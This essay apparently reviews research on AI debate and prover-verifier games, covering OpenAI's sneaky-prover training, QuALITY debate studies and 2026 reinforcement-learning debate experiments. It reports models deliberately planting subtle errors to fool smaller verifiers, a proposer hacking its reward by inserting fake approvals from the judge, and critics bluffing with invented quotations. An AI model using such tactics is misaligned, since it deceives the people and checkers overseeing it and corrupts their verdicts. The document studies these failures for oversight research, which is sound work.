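In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI deliberately trained a model to cheat. They wanted models to write solutions that are easy to check, and used the cheating model to make the checker harder to fool. A large model, called the prover, wrote solutions to grade-school word problems with known answers. The checker, a small model called the verifier, scored them. Both models came from the GPT-4 family, and in the main experiment the verifier was pretrained with a thousandth of the prover's compute.

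Each round of training went as follows:

1. The researchers collected solutions from the prover, half of them right and half wrong, and trained the verifier to score the right ones higher.
2. They trained the prover by reinforcement learning on a separate set of problems. Half the time its prompt asked for a helpful solution. The other half, the prompt asked for a "sneaky" one, with a subtle flaw that changed the answer.
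3. A helpful solution earned a reward if it was right and the verifier scored it highly. A sneaky solution earned a reward if it was wrong and the verifier scored it highly. Any solution that scored below average for its problem and role got a penalty.
4. Training stopped when the sneaky prover's wrong solutions scored as well as the helpful prover's right ones. The researchers added the new solutions to the verifier's training data, reset both models to their starting weights and began the next round.

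Because the weights were reset, only the verifier's data changed between rounds. A trick that worked in one round became a training example in the next, so the prover had to look for another. In theory, the game is stable only when the verifier accepts every right solution from the helpful prover and rejects every wrong one. The proof assumes that a prover can be any function, and Kirchner and colleagues note that they can't guarantee that neural networks will reach this stable point. *Neural Interactive Proofs*, which also trains models to play such games, argues that the game Kirchner and colleagues used has important theoretical limitations.

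Fooling the verifier took more and more training as the rounds went on. The researchers tested this separately by training new provers only to attack the verifier. When the verifier had a hundredth of the prover's compute, no attack after the first round succeeded within 8,000 training steps. When it had a thousandth, some attacks kept working for several more rounds. When the verifier was as large as the prover, further rounds didn't make it more robust, possibly because the prover could predict its mistakes more easily.

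One variant is closer to debate training because it had no sneaky role or instruction to cheat. The prover's only reward was the verifier's score. It was fairly good at the problems at first, but with enough training its accuracy fell below 20%. This took longer in later rounds. Rewarding a model only for convincing a weak checker can therefore produce wrong answers, even when nobody asks for them.

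### Eleven days in November

Early in training, the wrong solutions that scored well could be absurd. In one problem, Alex sells 60% of 120 glasses of lemonade, and the task is to find how many are left. An early sneaky solution included speculation that women who sell lemonade tend to have large families.

Later solutions were sometimes wrong in just one place. In one problem, two flatmates have 1,150 square feet to paint, and a $50 gallon of paint covers 400. The solution's only mistake is to divide 1,150 by 400 and get 3.25 instead of 2.875, so it rounds up to four gallons and has each flatmate pay $100, when three gallons would do and each should pay $75. Progress was uneven, though, and another solution from the same round contains the obvious error that November has 11 days.

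Kirchner and colleagues used GPT-4 to rate small portions of the solutions. Over the rounds, the average rating of the wrong solutions rose, which suggests that more of each solution was sound. The lowest rating in each wrong solution stayed very low, so GPT-4 could still detect that something was wrong.

The evidence about people is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests. Ten people judged the sneaky solutions, with one minute for each. Their accuracy was fairly high at first and fell over the rounds. But they saw the rounds in order over about a month, so fatigue could have caused the decline even if the solutions had not changed, although practice should have made them more accurate.

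In the larger experiment, 75 people made nearly 16,000 judgments but saw no sneaky solutions. The solutions came from the helpful prover, the prover before this training, and a model trained only to get right answers. Participants had 45 seconds per solution and no calculator or scratch paper. Over the rounds, they got faster and more accurate at judging the helpful prover's solutions.

In OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), the model trained only for right answers was the one that became hard to check. Its solutions grew longer, solved the same problem in several ways and eventually became almost unintelligible, though the answers were usually right. People made nearly twice as many errors when checking these solutions as when checking less heavily optimised ones. The model's training did not reward it for fooling anyone, so if a debater's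 arguments become hard to follow during training, the judge's verdicts may not be the cause.

### Are newer checkers harder to fool?

Reward models have weaknesses that training could exploit. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five high-quality reward models and found that they still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Some also favoured the style of particular models or were affected by the order of the answers. A simple correction reduced the more superficial biases without making the reward models worse overall. A model could exploit any of the judge's biases without putting a hard-to-find flaw in its answer.

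A more recent checker did fairly well against a prover that had not been trained to deceive it. In *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Claude Sonnet 4.6 was given the right answers to difficult science questions and had to defend wrong ones to the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 for up to 12 rounds. Haiku accepted the wrong answer in 12 of 198 runs. The number rose to 18 when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and that it should keep up a convincing defence, but the difference could be due to chance. The paper cautions that results from these two strategies are little guide to what an adaptive prover could do. Reinforcement learning could build on the 18 successes, so the rate could be higher after training.

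*Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) proposes a follow-up to OpenAI's game. In the original, the helpful prover was less accurate than a model trained only for right answers, a loss of accuracy known as the legibility tax. The new version first trains a solver to be accurate, then trains a separate "translator" to rewrite its solutions in a form that is easy to check. A sneaky translator argues for wrong answers, and the researchers tell it the right answer so that it can avoid it without solving the problem. This could make the game a tougher test of hidden errors, since the sneaky translator can concentrate on persuasion. The game is still meant to make solutions checkable, and the sneaky translator only writes rival solutions, with no turn to criticise anyone's.

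### Could an able opponent have found the errors?

These experiments clearly meet the first of the four conditions for an obfuscated argument, because checkers accepted false claims. Readers accepted 70.2% of the wrong answers from the model trained with the general reward model, and the verifier repeatedly accepted the sneaky prover's wrong solutions.

Few of the published examples consist only of steps that look sound when checked alone. A reader can find the error in the paint calculation with a calculator, and can spot an invented quotation by checking the passage. The tangled programs don't qualify either, because the students couldn't follow the code well enough to find any part of it sound. The subtle mistakes about cause and effect come closer, but they are a handful of examples that the researchers picked out by reading.

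There is some evidence that false answers came to resemble true ones. Kirchner and colleagues trained a very small model to tell helpful solutions from sneaky ones. It could do so almost perfectly by the end of the first round, but in the last round it did about as well as guessing. The sneaky prover's style no longer gave it away, at least to a model that small. This is worrying for any judge who hopes to spot obfuscation by style, although the sneaky solutions still contained an arithmetic error that a careful reader could find.

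Neither study tested the condition about the opponent. In the reading task, an opponent with the full passage could have pointed out that a quotation was invented. In the programming task, an opponent could have run more tests than a student writes in ten minutes and shown the judge an input on which the program fails. GPT-4's low ratings suggest that a capable critic could have found many of the sneaky prover's errors. But GPT-4 wasn't an equal opponent with the same computing budget, and Kirchner and colleagues don't report whether the portion it rated lowest contained the mistake.

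Most of what these models learned therefore looks like judge exploitation. They learned to make errors, some of them subtle, that a hurried person or a much smaller model would miss. An opponent changes what training rewards, because an invented quotation no longer earns reward once the opponent points it out and the judge agrees. The model might then learn to give true answers, or to make errors that its opponent can't find either.

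## What did debates about texts the judge cannot read show?

In four studies from 2023 and 2024, two debaters argued before a judge who could not see the text they were debating. All four used QuALITY, the dataset from Wen and colleagues' reading task. In two of the studies, judges became more accurate as the debaters got better at winning, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that skilled debaters mostly learn to obfuscate. But the set-up gave debaters very little opportunity to obfuscate.

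### A story that only the debaters can read

QuALITY is a set of multiple-choice questions about texts of several thousand words. The debate studies used questions that most people got wrong after 45 seconds with the text but people with unlimited time got right. Most of the texts were old science-fiction stories, so judges could rarely guess the answer from general knowledge.

Each question comes with four answers. The researchers kept the correct one and the most tempting wrong one, and assigned one to each debater. Irving and colleagues had let debaters choose their own answers. Assigning them means that exactly one debater in every debate argues for a false answer, and the experimenters know which one. The judge sees the question, the two answers and the speeches. Guessing would be right half the time.

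Debaters can quote the story. In the studies with AI debaters, software checks each quote against the text and labels it verified if the words match. Quotes that don't match get a different label, even if the debater only made a copying error. The researchers told AI judges to trust only verified quotes.

### Student debaters and a blind judge

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used people in every role, as Barnes and Christiano had done. Its 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. A debater could write up to 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotes. The judge could ask questions, gave a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop. Judges lost a few points for each extra round, which discouraged them from continuing until they had effectively read the story.

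Judges were right in 84% of the 154 debates and 74% of the 96 consultancies, a barely statistically significant difference (p = 0.04). On average, the debates revealed only 3.5% of the story, compared with 5.8% for the consultancies. The highest possible accuracy was probably around 92.5%, because the debaters considered some of the official answers arguable or wrong.

The team also tried GPT-4 as a debater and a consultant. Judges were right in 78% of its debates and 80% of its consultancies, with no detectable difference between the two. As a consultant, GPT-4 was bad at misleading judges. They were right 87% of the time when it argued for the wrong answer, but only 74% of the time when it argued for the right one. Human consultants who argued for the wrong answer misled the judge 40% of the time.

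Michael and colleagues take these figures as evidence that judges do better with more skilled debaters and worse with more skilled consultants. The averages point that way, but the figures compare only two levels of skill, people differ from GPT-4 in more than skill, and the gap between human and AI debates was not statistically significant.

They then read every human debate and consultancy that the judge got wrong and noted the causes. In 52% of the consultancy errors, the judge failed to get key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. An opponent who had read the story could have quoted that evidence, so this isn't an obfuscated argument in the sense used here, although the paper's abstract describes it as "obfuscating the relevant evidence".

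The debate errors had more ordinary causes, and some errors had more than one. In 46% of the errors, the honest debater failed to use important evidence. In 38%, the judge overlooked a clear argument from the honest side, and in 25%, the judge stopped after one round, before either debater could answer the other. The category closest to obfuscation, debates that even an attentive judge would find hard to follow, accounts for 4% of the errors, or about one debate.

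Michael and colleagues report that obfuscated arguments were not a significant problem in their setting. They note that the 2020 physics debates had a recursive structure, no quotable evidence and no questions from the judge, and that Barnes and Christiano were looking for the limits of the best possible play. They also accept that their own debaters may have missed strong dishonest strategies. Reading the transcripts wouldn't reveal this, because a reader would have to invent a better lie and then guess whether the honest debater could have answered it. Michael and colleagues suggest putting more optimisation pressure on the debaters, which may only be practical with AI.

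### Choosing the most persuasive speeches

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) applied some of that pressure without training the debaters. In one method, best-of-N, the debater wrote several speeches and a model that couldn't see the story chose the one most likely to persuade the judge. In another, revision, a model criticised a draft and the debater rewrote it using the most helpful criticism. Best-of-N worked better. They combined these methods with four language models to produce 20 debaters of varying strength.

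The researchers ran a tournament between the debaters and gave each one an Elo rating, as in chess. A debater rated 100 points above its opponent should win about 64% of the time. The ratings depend only on whom the judge believes, so calculating them doesn't require knowing the right answers.

Debates lasted three rounds. The researchers limited each speech to 150 words because AI judges favoured longer arguments, even when they were worse. The table shows how often judges chose the right answer when GPT-4-Turbo argued and each speech was the best of 16 attempts.

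| What the judge had | AI judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| Only the question and the two answers | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

The trend matters more here than the averages. When each debater argued against a copy of itself, judges were more accurate with higher-rated debaters. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage was larger for stronger debaters. But as Khan and colleagues optimised consultants, the consultants improved more at defending wrong answers than right ones, and the judge became less accurate.

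The consultancy result was partly due to the judge, which, as mentioned earlier, believed the model arguing to it about 90% of the time. Consultants argue for the wrong answer half the time, so a judge that always believed them would have 50% accuracy. The accuracy of an AI judge that tends to agree with whoever is talking will therefore approach 50% as consultants become more persuasive.

To test how much the quotes contributed, Khan and colleagues also ran debates with only arguments or only quotes. The AI judge was less accurate with arguments alone than with both, and more accurate with quotes alone. The researchers kept the arguments because they make a debate more natural for people to read, but the arguments seem to have helped the dishonest debaters more than the honest ones.

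Longer debates didn't help either. GPT-4-Turbo judged debates of up to six rounds about as well as shorter ones, while the weaker GPT-3.5-Turbo got much worse after two rounds. Khan and colleagues suspect that the dishonest side becomes more persuasive to AI judges as a debate goes on. This could be an early sign of obfuscation, but a weak judge might also lose track of a long transcript, and the experiment doesn't distinguish the two. Human judges most often made mistakes because the honest debater argued weakly, usually by choosing poor quotes.

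### Early training at Anthropic

Anthropic had already tried training debaters with reinforcement learning. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (Radhakrishnan, 2023) describes experiments with versions of Claude 2. In earlier attempts, the models had failed to engage with their opponents and lost coherence over several rounds, so Radhakrishnan limited each debate to one speech per side. Neither debater saw the other's speech, though each could try to anticipate it.

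One model wrote both speeches. The winning speech earned a reward equal to the judge's preference for its answer over the other, and the losing speech received an equal penalty. In some runs, the judge also trained on the correct answers.

Later versions of the debater beat earlier ones, so training made it more persuasive. Radhakrishnan read about 30 debates without knowing which version had written them, and thought that the arguments and the choice of evidence had improved. Averaged over all the debaters, accuracy on 500 new questions rose from 73.1% for earlier versions of the judge to 77.7% for later ones. But when he compared debaters of different strengths, he found no strong effect on judge accuracy, which he attributed to the limited ability of current models.

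The judge may also have needed the debates less than the design suggests. A "blind" judge that saw only the question and the two answers was right about 67% of the time, well above the 50% expected from guessing.

The research agenda behind these experiments lets a judge respond to obfuscated arguments by leaving a debate undecided if neither side makes a clear and convincing case, so a debater can't win just by confusing the judge. The experiments didn't test this, because the judge always had to pick an answer. They could hardly have tested obfuscation either, since debaters can't look for flaws in arguments they never see.

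### Training on the judge's confidence

*Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) was the first paper to report that training debaters made a judge more accurate. Arnesen and colleagues had concerns about the evidence from Khan and colleagues because the judge was too ready to agree with consultants, and because it was unclear whether the judge's accuracy still rose with debaters' skill among the strongest debaters.

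The researchers started by training a better judge. The original GPT-4-Turbo was overconfident and agreed with consultants 72% of the time, even before the consultants were trained. The researchers fine-tuned it on human verdicts from the two earlier studies. This made it more accurate and better calibrated, meaning that when it was 70% confident, it was right about 70% of the time. Calibration mattered because they wanted to use the judge's confidence as the reward.

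The debater was Llama-3-8B, a small model adapted to read long texts. It first learned to imitate speeches from the earlier studies, by both people and GPT-4-Turbo. Then it trained by self-play, using a version of direct preference optimisation (DPO). Ordinary DPO shows a model two outputs for the same prompt and makes the preferred one more likely. In a debate, though, it isn't obvious how good an opening speech is until the debate has finished, so Arnesen and colleagues let each debate branch:

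1. The model debates a copy of itself, and the researchers pick one side at random to study.
2. That side writes two opening speeches. Its opponent writes one, which goes into both versions of the debate.
3. In each version, the chosen side writes two second speeches, which produces four complete debates.
4. The judge reads all four and states its confidence in the chosen side's answer. A second speech gets the confidence from its own debate, and an opening speech gets the average from the two debates that followed it.

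Each branching debate therefore gives three pairs of speeches to compare. Suppose one opening speech leads to confidences of 80% and 70%, and the other to 60% and 50%, so their average scores are 0.75 and 0.55. Ordinary DPO would record only that the first speech was better. Arnesen and colleagues multiply the difference of 0.2 by 7 and apply the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^−x), to get a target preference of about 80%. If the scores had been 0.56 and 0.55, the target would have been about 52%, and the model would have learned almost nothing from the pair. Models trained this way beat a model trained with ordinary DPO.

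The reward never depended on the right answer. Training used 1,252 questions and two rounds of data collection, with a penalty for moving too far from the model trained only by imitation.

The fully trained debater beat the imitation-only version 82.5% of the time. On 433 new questions, the judge was about 4 percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debater than with the imitation-only version (p < 10⁻⁶). Arnesen and colleagues call the relationship between debating skill and judge accuracy small but significant, and they found it on both easier and harder questions. Consultants also became more persuasive. The judge agreed with them about 50% of the time, up from 36%, but its accuracy showed no clear trend.

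### More quotes, little refutation

To find out why debate did better, Arnesen and colleagues compared it with three forms of consultancy. They counted a question as easier if the debater trained only by imitation would have chosen the right answer. This was true of 66% of questions. The figures are averages over all stages of training.

| What the judge reads | All questions | Easier | Harder |
|---|---|---|---|
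| One consultant's case for one answer | 68% | 73.5% | 56.7% |
| A separate case for each answer, with the two verdicts averaged | 72% | 79.2% | 59.3% |
| Both cases side by side, with no replies | 75% | 82.2% | 62.0% |
| A debate, with replies | 77% | 82.5% | 65.7% |

Most of the improvement comes from hearing both sides and comparing them. Debate adds only two more points, and even these may not come from the replies. In a separate experiment, each side gave one speech and could not reply, and judges were as accurate as in the two-speech debates. Judges still tended to be more accurate with debaters trained on one-speech debates than with consultants trained on one speech. Training against a rival therefore seems to have improved what the debaters said.

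The clearest change was in the use of evidence. The fully trained debater quoted 96% more words than the version trained only by imitation. But consultants quoted 70% fewer, although this result was barely significant. By the end of training, 98% of what a consultant quoted in its second speech had already appeared in its first.

The debaters' new skills also worked on a judge they had never trained against. Their win rates with an ordinary GPT-4o judge had a 0.98 correlation with their win rates with the training judge. For consultants the correlation was only 0.51, which suggests that they had partly learned to exploit the training judge's quirks.

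The published transcripts show how limited these debaters were. The imitation-only model sometimes repeats a few sentences until its speech is cut off. The trained model quotes more and repeats itself less, but it also bluffs. In one debate about what a man wanted to ask his girlfriend, the opponent quotes him saying he'll need a wife "for at least a year or two". The trained model replies that this quote isn't in the text and gives what it calls the actual wording, which is identical. The judge can see that the quote is verified. In another debate, discussing a passage in which two characters sit down "across from her", the trained model insists that the two met only each other.

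### Could obfuscation have shown itself?

The opponent in these debates could search the whole story. The stories in Michael and colleagues' study averaged 27,700 characters, or roughly 5,000 words, short enough for a person or a model to read in full. Barnes and Christiano's recipe needs sub-claims that neither side can settle, but both debaters can look up most claims about what happens in a short story. A claim about a character's motives may be less certain. Michael and colleagues deliberately left out questions that a sentence or two could settle, so their debates did involve some interpretation. Even so, an opponent can test each step of an interpretation against a text that both sides have read.

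A long argument wouldn't have fitted into the debates either. Khan and colleagues limited each debater to 450 words in total, probably too few for the honest physics arguments from 2020. These studies also didn't use recursion to narrow the dispute to one branch, so the judge read the whole debate. The debaters therefore had to make arguments small enough to state in full, the kind that Barnes and Christiano thought debate could verify.

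The most important limitation may be that refutation had little effect. An obfuscated argument has an advantage over a simple lie only if simple lies get caught. If the opponent's reply barely changes the judge's verdict, a lie that the opponent could expose in one sentence earns almost as much reward as one that nobody could locate, so training does little to favour the more elaborate lie. Debaters in Arnesen and colleagues' study did have to compete with a rival's evidence, but this rewards better quotes rather than arguments that withstand scrutiny.

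The models may also have been poor liars to begin with. Khan and colleagues found that theirs often conceded when they had to defend a wrong answer, and note that all of them had been through RLHF, which tends to make models honest. Michael and colleagues warn against relying on such models, because if training never explores good dishonest strategies, honest debaters never learn to counter them, and the strategies could appear later in more capable systems. Arnesen and colleagues similarly qualify their own result, saying that stronger models might still find something like obfuscated arguments.

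Finally, average accuracy can rise while a few debates go wrong in a new way. Imagine 100 debates in which the judge makes 27 mistakes before training. Training improves the honest side's quotes, which corrects six of the mistakes, but it also produces two obfuscated arguments that win debates the judge used to get right. The judge now makes 23 mistakes. Accuracy has risen by four points, as it did in the real experiment, and nothing in the average reveals the two new failures. (Whether an experiment could reliably detect so few is a separate problem.)

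None of the four studies measured localisation, though they could have done so fairly easily, because the experimenters assigned the sides and always knew which argument was for the false answer. Michael and colleagues released their debates, so someone could still record how often the honest debater identified the flaw. With so few errors and such short arguments, the results would probably be reassuring, but they would provide a baseline for human debaters.

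### What the rise in accuracy counts against

Despite these limitations, the results are evidence against a strong, general tendency for winning to favour obfuscation. If training a model to win debates mainly taught it to make false answers impossible to refute, the debater with the wrong answer would gain more from training than the debater with the right one, and judge accuracy would fall. Khan and colleagues found that the debater with the right answer gained more. In Arnesen and colleagues' experiment, training made the debater far more persuasive, and accuracy rose even on the harder questions.

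These studies are much weaker evidence about whether models learn to obfuscate only on some tasks. Trained models might obfuscate only when arguments are long and their flaws are hard to find, in which case debates about short stories would still look much as they did here. In Radhakrishnan's experiment, the debaters also became more persuasive without clearly making the judge more accurate, which slightly weakens the case against obfuscation.

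The improvement came from Arnesen and colleagues' debaters learning to quote more, since every additional quote shows the judge a little more of the hidden story. Quoting more was an honest way to become more persuasive, and it was probably much easier to learn than obfuscation. The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* notes that these studies made the supervisor more accurate, whereas the eventual aim is to train more accurate models. A model that has to solve a hard mathematics problem has no passage to quote that settles the answer, so it has to persuade the judge with its reasoning, which is also where the flaw in an obfuscated argument would be hidden.

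## What do debaters learn when reinforcement learning rewards winning?

In 2026, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*) and, separately, Wells and colleagues trained debaters on competition mathematics problems. In both experiments, the proposer got better at mathematics and the critic learned to bluff. A third team trained much smaller models on a protocol designed to prevent obfuscation, and the models learned almost nothing.

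None of the three teams reports an argument that clearly meets the four conditions for obfuscation. The models mostly learned to exploit the judge. A few behaviours come closer to obfuscation, but nobody has examined them in enough detail to tell whether they qualify.

### A critic that always objects

Wells and colleagues trained Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, on the harder questions from MATH, a collection of school competition problems. The same model played both the proposer, which wrote a solution, and the critic, which responded. In a longer version, the proposer then replied and the critic responded again. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model, which had no answer key.

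For comparison, the researchers also trained the model in one setup without a critic, rewarding it for convincing the judge, and in another with an answer key. They expected debate's results to fall between those of the other two. That happened with the weak judge, and the proposer's accuracy on new questions rose during every run. When Qwen itself was the judge, the results were hard to tell apart, probably because Qwen could already classify solutions almost perfectly at the start.

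As the proposer's answers improved, the judge's verdicts got worse. About 50 training steps into the longer game, the weak judge's agreement with the truth began to fall sharply, mostly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The Qwen judge declined in the same way, but more slowly.

The transcripts showed that this happened because the critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emotional language, repeating that it was incomplete or fell short of a proof. Wells and colleagues call these spurious critiques. In the longer game, the critic also learned to accept the solution in its opening critique and declare it wrong in its last turn. The proposer could reply only between those turns, when it had no attack to answer.

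Wells and colleagues blame two features of the game. The critic earns more whenever the judge rejects the solution, so it gains nothing by admitting that a solution is right. The critic also speaks last in both versions. They suggest penalising critiques that the proposer can show to be spurious, or having both sides submit their final statements at the same time, but they had not yet tested either change.

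The proposer kept improving even though the judge rejected correct answers, because the training algorithm compares each attempt with other attempts at the same question. If the judge accepts 20% of correct solutions and 5% of wrong ones, correct solutions still score higher on average, so training makes them more likely. The proposer stops learning only when the judge accepts right and wrong solutions at the same rate.

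These results come from a single random seed. The researchers also put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the run without a critic, so the comparison may be biased in favour of debate. The critic's behaviour is probably the more reliable finding, since it appeared with both judges.

### A critic with a word limit

Kenton and colleagues wanted to know whether debate could prevent a known problem with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts supply the reward for training another. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on problems similar to those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed unchanged during training and could solve about two-thirds of the problems itself. The trained model solved slightly fewer at first but soon surpassed the judge.

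They compared four ways of giving rewards:

1. With no critic, the proposer writes a solution and the judge decides whether its final answer is right.
2. In the basic debate, a critic reads the solution and responds before the judge decides.
3. In a debate with a rebuttal, the proposer also answers the critic.
4. With an answer key, the proposer earns a reward only if its answer is correct. This run shows roughly how well the other methods could hope to do.

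One model learns both roles, proposer and critic. Each player reasons before it writes, and neither the judge nor the opponent sees that reasoning. The judge votes eight times on each debate, and each player's reward is its share of the votes. If six votes favour the proposer, the proposer gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

The researchers measured the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, described earlier, which depends on four counts: correct solutions accepted (A), correct solutions rejected (B), wrong solutions accepted (C) and wrong solutions rejected (D). The formula is

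(A × D − B × C) / √((A + B)(A + C)(B + D)(C + D)).

If a judge sees 100 solutions, 75 of them correct, and accepts 70 of the correct ones and 10 of the wrong ones, its coefficient is 0.58. If it accepts 20 of the wrong ones instead, the coefficient drops to 0.19, although accuracy falls only from 85% to 75%. The coefficient drops to 0.12 if the judge still accepts 10 wrong solutions but rejects 35 correct ones, which might happen when a critic browbeats it. Only the increase in wrong solutions accepted could come from a proposer's obfuscated arguments, so to tell the two cases apart, readers need the numbers of correct and wrong solutions that the judge accepted and rejected, as well as the coefficient.

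Without a critic, the proposer's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell, and the judge's score declined steadily. With a critic, the judge's score stayed stable for much longer and accuracy held near its peak. Peak accuracy was only modestly higher with debate, at 74.7% compared with 72.6% without a critic. Using the answer key gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between having no critic and having the answer key.

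The difference in peaks is less certain than it looks, because Kenton and colleagues pooled four debate runs with slightly different settings and three runs without a critic, and had only one run with the answer key. They calculate a 99.87% probability that debate has the higher peak, but acknowledge that this is overconfident because it treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. The stability matters more in practice than the height of the peak, because a developer without an answer key can't tell when accuracy has peaked and so can't stop training at the right moment.

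### What the proposer stopped doing

Without a critic, the proposer learned to insert comments approving its own solution, written as if by the judge or by "Bob", the critic's name in the prompts. About 90% of its outputs did this by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. The judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

One published example concerns a secretary who types letters from the top of a pile. The boss adds nine letters during the day, in order, and by lunch the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many orders are possible for the afternoon's typing. The proposer answered 128 because it assumed that letter 9 always arrives after lunch and before any other afternoon typing. But the secretary might have typed letter 9 in the morning, or it might arrive after she has typed some of the afternoon's letters.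 If *k* of the first seven letters remain after lunch, there are *k* + 2 possibilities for letter 9, and adding these up over every possible pile gives the correct answer, 704. The proposer accompanied its mistake with remarks such as "Bob can't find flaws", and the judge repeated the assumption and accepted the answer of 128.

Training against a critic mostly removed these tricks, though the proposer still took shortcuts and occasionally declared a problem faulty. Early in training, the critic often conceded that a solution was right. Later it rarely did, even with a version of its prompt that told it to confirm correct solutions. It settled into two main strategies. It pointed out steps that the proposer really had skipped or failed to justify, which the judge found convincing. It also quibbled over the wording of problems, for example by asking whether a number had to be real, which won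 some votes but rarely a majority.

The critic, which was as able as the proposer, could find subtle flaws and explain them briefly. In one problem, the proposer had to minimise an expression built from ratios of three positive numbers. It found a lower limit for part of the expression and assumed that the numbers could reach that limit. Its answer was about 15.86, less than 1% below the true minimum of about 15.97. The critic, limited to 100 words, explained that at the supposed minimum an equation that needed three positive roots had only one real root. The judge worked through the algebra and agreed.

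Kenton and colleagues also trained a proposer with instructions to solve the problem in private, choose one subtle mistake that would change the answer, and present the result as an honest attempt. At first it followed the instructions, though often clumsily, and it sometimes revealed the plan to the judge. As training went on, it stopped following them and solved the problems correctly, reaching about the same peak accuracy as a proposer with normal instructions.

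This suggests that planting a flaw earns less reward than answering correctly when the model can solve the problem. Accuracy also recovered in the run without a critic, so we can't attribute the recovery to the critic. The finding also doesn't cover the problems the model can't solve, which make up about a quarter of the total even at its highest accuracy. On those problems, the proposer can increase its reward only by making a wrong answer more convincing.

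### Did both sides keep learning?

In self-play, a steady win rate can hide a lot of learning because both sides may be improving at the same pace. To check for this, Kenton and colleagues used cross-play, in which a proposer from one stage of training debates a critic from another. They saved copies of the model during training and tested each one against opponents from slightly earlier and slightly later in the run.

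Later proposers won more often against a fixed critic during roughly the first 40% of training, while later critics improved against a fixed proposer for only about the first 25%. After that, neither side improved consistently, and there was no clear sign that the players were cycling through earlier strategies.

The proposer therefore kept gaining for a while after the critic had apparently stopped. The proposer might have been making arguments that the critic could no longer fault, but better mathematics would produce the same pattern, and the proposer's accuracy was still rising at the time. Win rates from cross-play can't separate these explanations because a win depends on the judge as well as on what the critic found.

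### When the judge can't think for itself

The normal judge could solve most of the problems itself, so it had limited need for the debate. Kenton and colleagues therefore weakened it by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to under 50 words. Its verdicts remained most accurate in debates with a rebuttal, less accurate in basic debates, and least accurate with no critic. The proposer's accuracy followed the same order.

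This judge was easily swayed, and the critic relied mainly on what the researchers call "audacious bluffs". It routinely invented quotations from the solution or claimed that the proposer had misread the question, using bold type and capital letters for emphasis. Its valid criticisms were almost always about copying mistakes.

When given a rebuttal, the proposer responded with bold type, capitals and accusations of its own. But the judge seemed to pay more attention to the mathematics, and the proposer ended up almost as accurate as in basic debates with the normal judge. This is probably because the proposer can deny an invented quotation, and the judge can check the solution to see who is right. The judge's score still declined at about the same rate as in basic debates with the normal judge, but from a lower starting point. With the normal judge, adding a rebuttal didn't help in preliminary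 runs.

The critic needed a word limit, because critics without one grew verbose and won almost every debate. Kenton and colleagues tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and enforced them with prompts and penalties. At 150 words, the critic became more aggressive and could occasionally dominate the game, although the proposer's accuracy remained stable. The researchers think debate training will normally lead the players to exploit the judge unless something restrains them.

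The limit also makes obfuscation harder to recognise, because a critic that has found a flaw may not have room to explain it. Reading the critic's private reasoning might show whether it had found one.

### Why did the critics turn out differently?

The two experiments on mathematics seem to conflict, since debate training ruined the judge's verdicts in one and protected them in the other. Kenton and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of the problems explains the difference. Wells and colleagues' model could already solve most of its questions, and its critics and judges also had little room to improve. Kenton and colleagues think this is why Wells and colleagues limited the model's reasoning to 768 tokens, which artificially weakened it.

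The difficulty of the questions also changes what the critic is rewarded for. If 95% of solutions are correct, a critic that wins only when it finds a real mistake wins at most 5% of the time, so nearly all the reward available to it comes from persuading the judge to reject correct solutions. If a third of solutions are wrong, as they were at the start of the Google DeepMind experiment, the critic can get much more reward by finding real errors. This could explain why one critic learned to point out gaps while the other learned to denounce everything.

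The judges also differed, and some independent evidence suggests that this matters. In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) trained two small models on school mathematics against several fixed judges, with no critic. The judges accepted more and more solutions, but accuracy rose by no more than four percentage points in any of the 12 combinations of model and judge. Judges that were better at telling correct solutions from incorrect ones were generally fooled less deeply (a correlation of −0.69). But 12 combinations are too few to formally separate the effect of the judge's ability from the effect of the gap in ability between judge and model.

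The two teams' critics look rather alike under similar conditions. When Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge, their critic began to bluff much as the Qwen critic had. When they removed the word limit, the critic won nearly every time.

Wells and colleagues' explanation must be incomplete. The critic in Kenton and colleagues' basic debate also had the last word and received no reward for admitting that a solution was right, but the normal judge's verdicts stayed stable. Those incentives may be enough to make a critic argue against every solution, while its success may depend on the judge's ability and the length of the critique. Neither team varied the difficulty, the judge, the word limit and the order of speeches one at a time across comparable runs, so we can only guess at the relative importance of each.

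Both teams can accept some bad behaviour from the critic because neither plans to deploy it. The Google DeepMind team explains in its blog version of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that it would keep only the proposer's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. The team mostly doesn't mind what the critic does if the training signal is accurate. But a critic that attacks every solution in the same way would be of little use against an obfuscated argument, because its criticisms wouldn't help the judge tell flawed solutions from sound ones.

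### The protocol meant to prevent obfuscation

Guan and Hou trained models on prover-estimator debate, the protocol in which the critic gives probabilities instead of looking for the flaw. They used questions from QuALITY, and both players could read the passage. The proposer started with the claim that one answer was correct and split it into smaller claims. The critic gave each smaller claim a probability, and the proposer chose one to split again. At the end, GPT-5 mini or Gemini 2.0 Flash checked the remaining claim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

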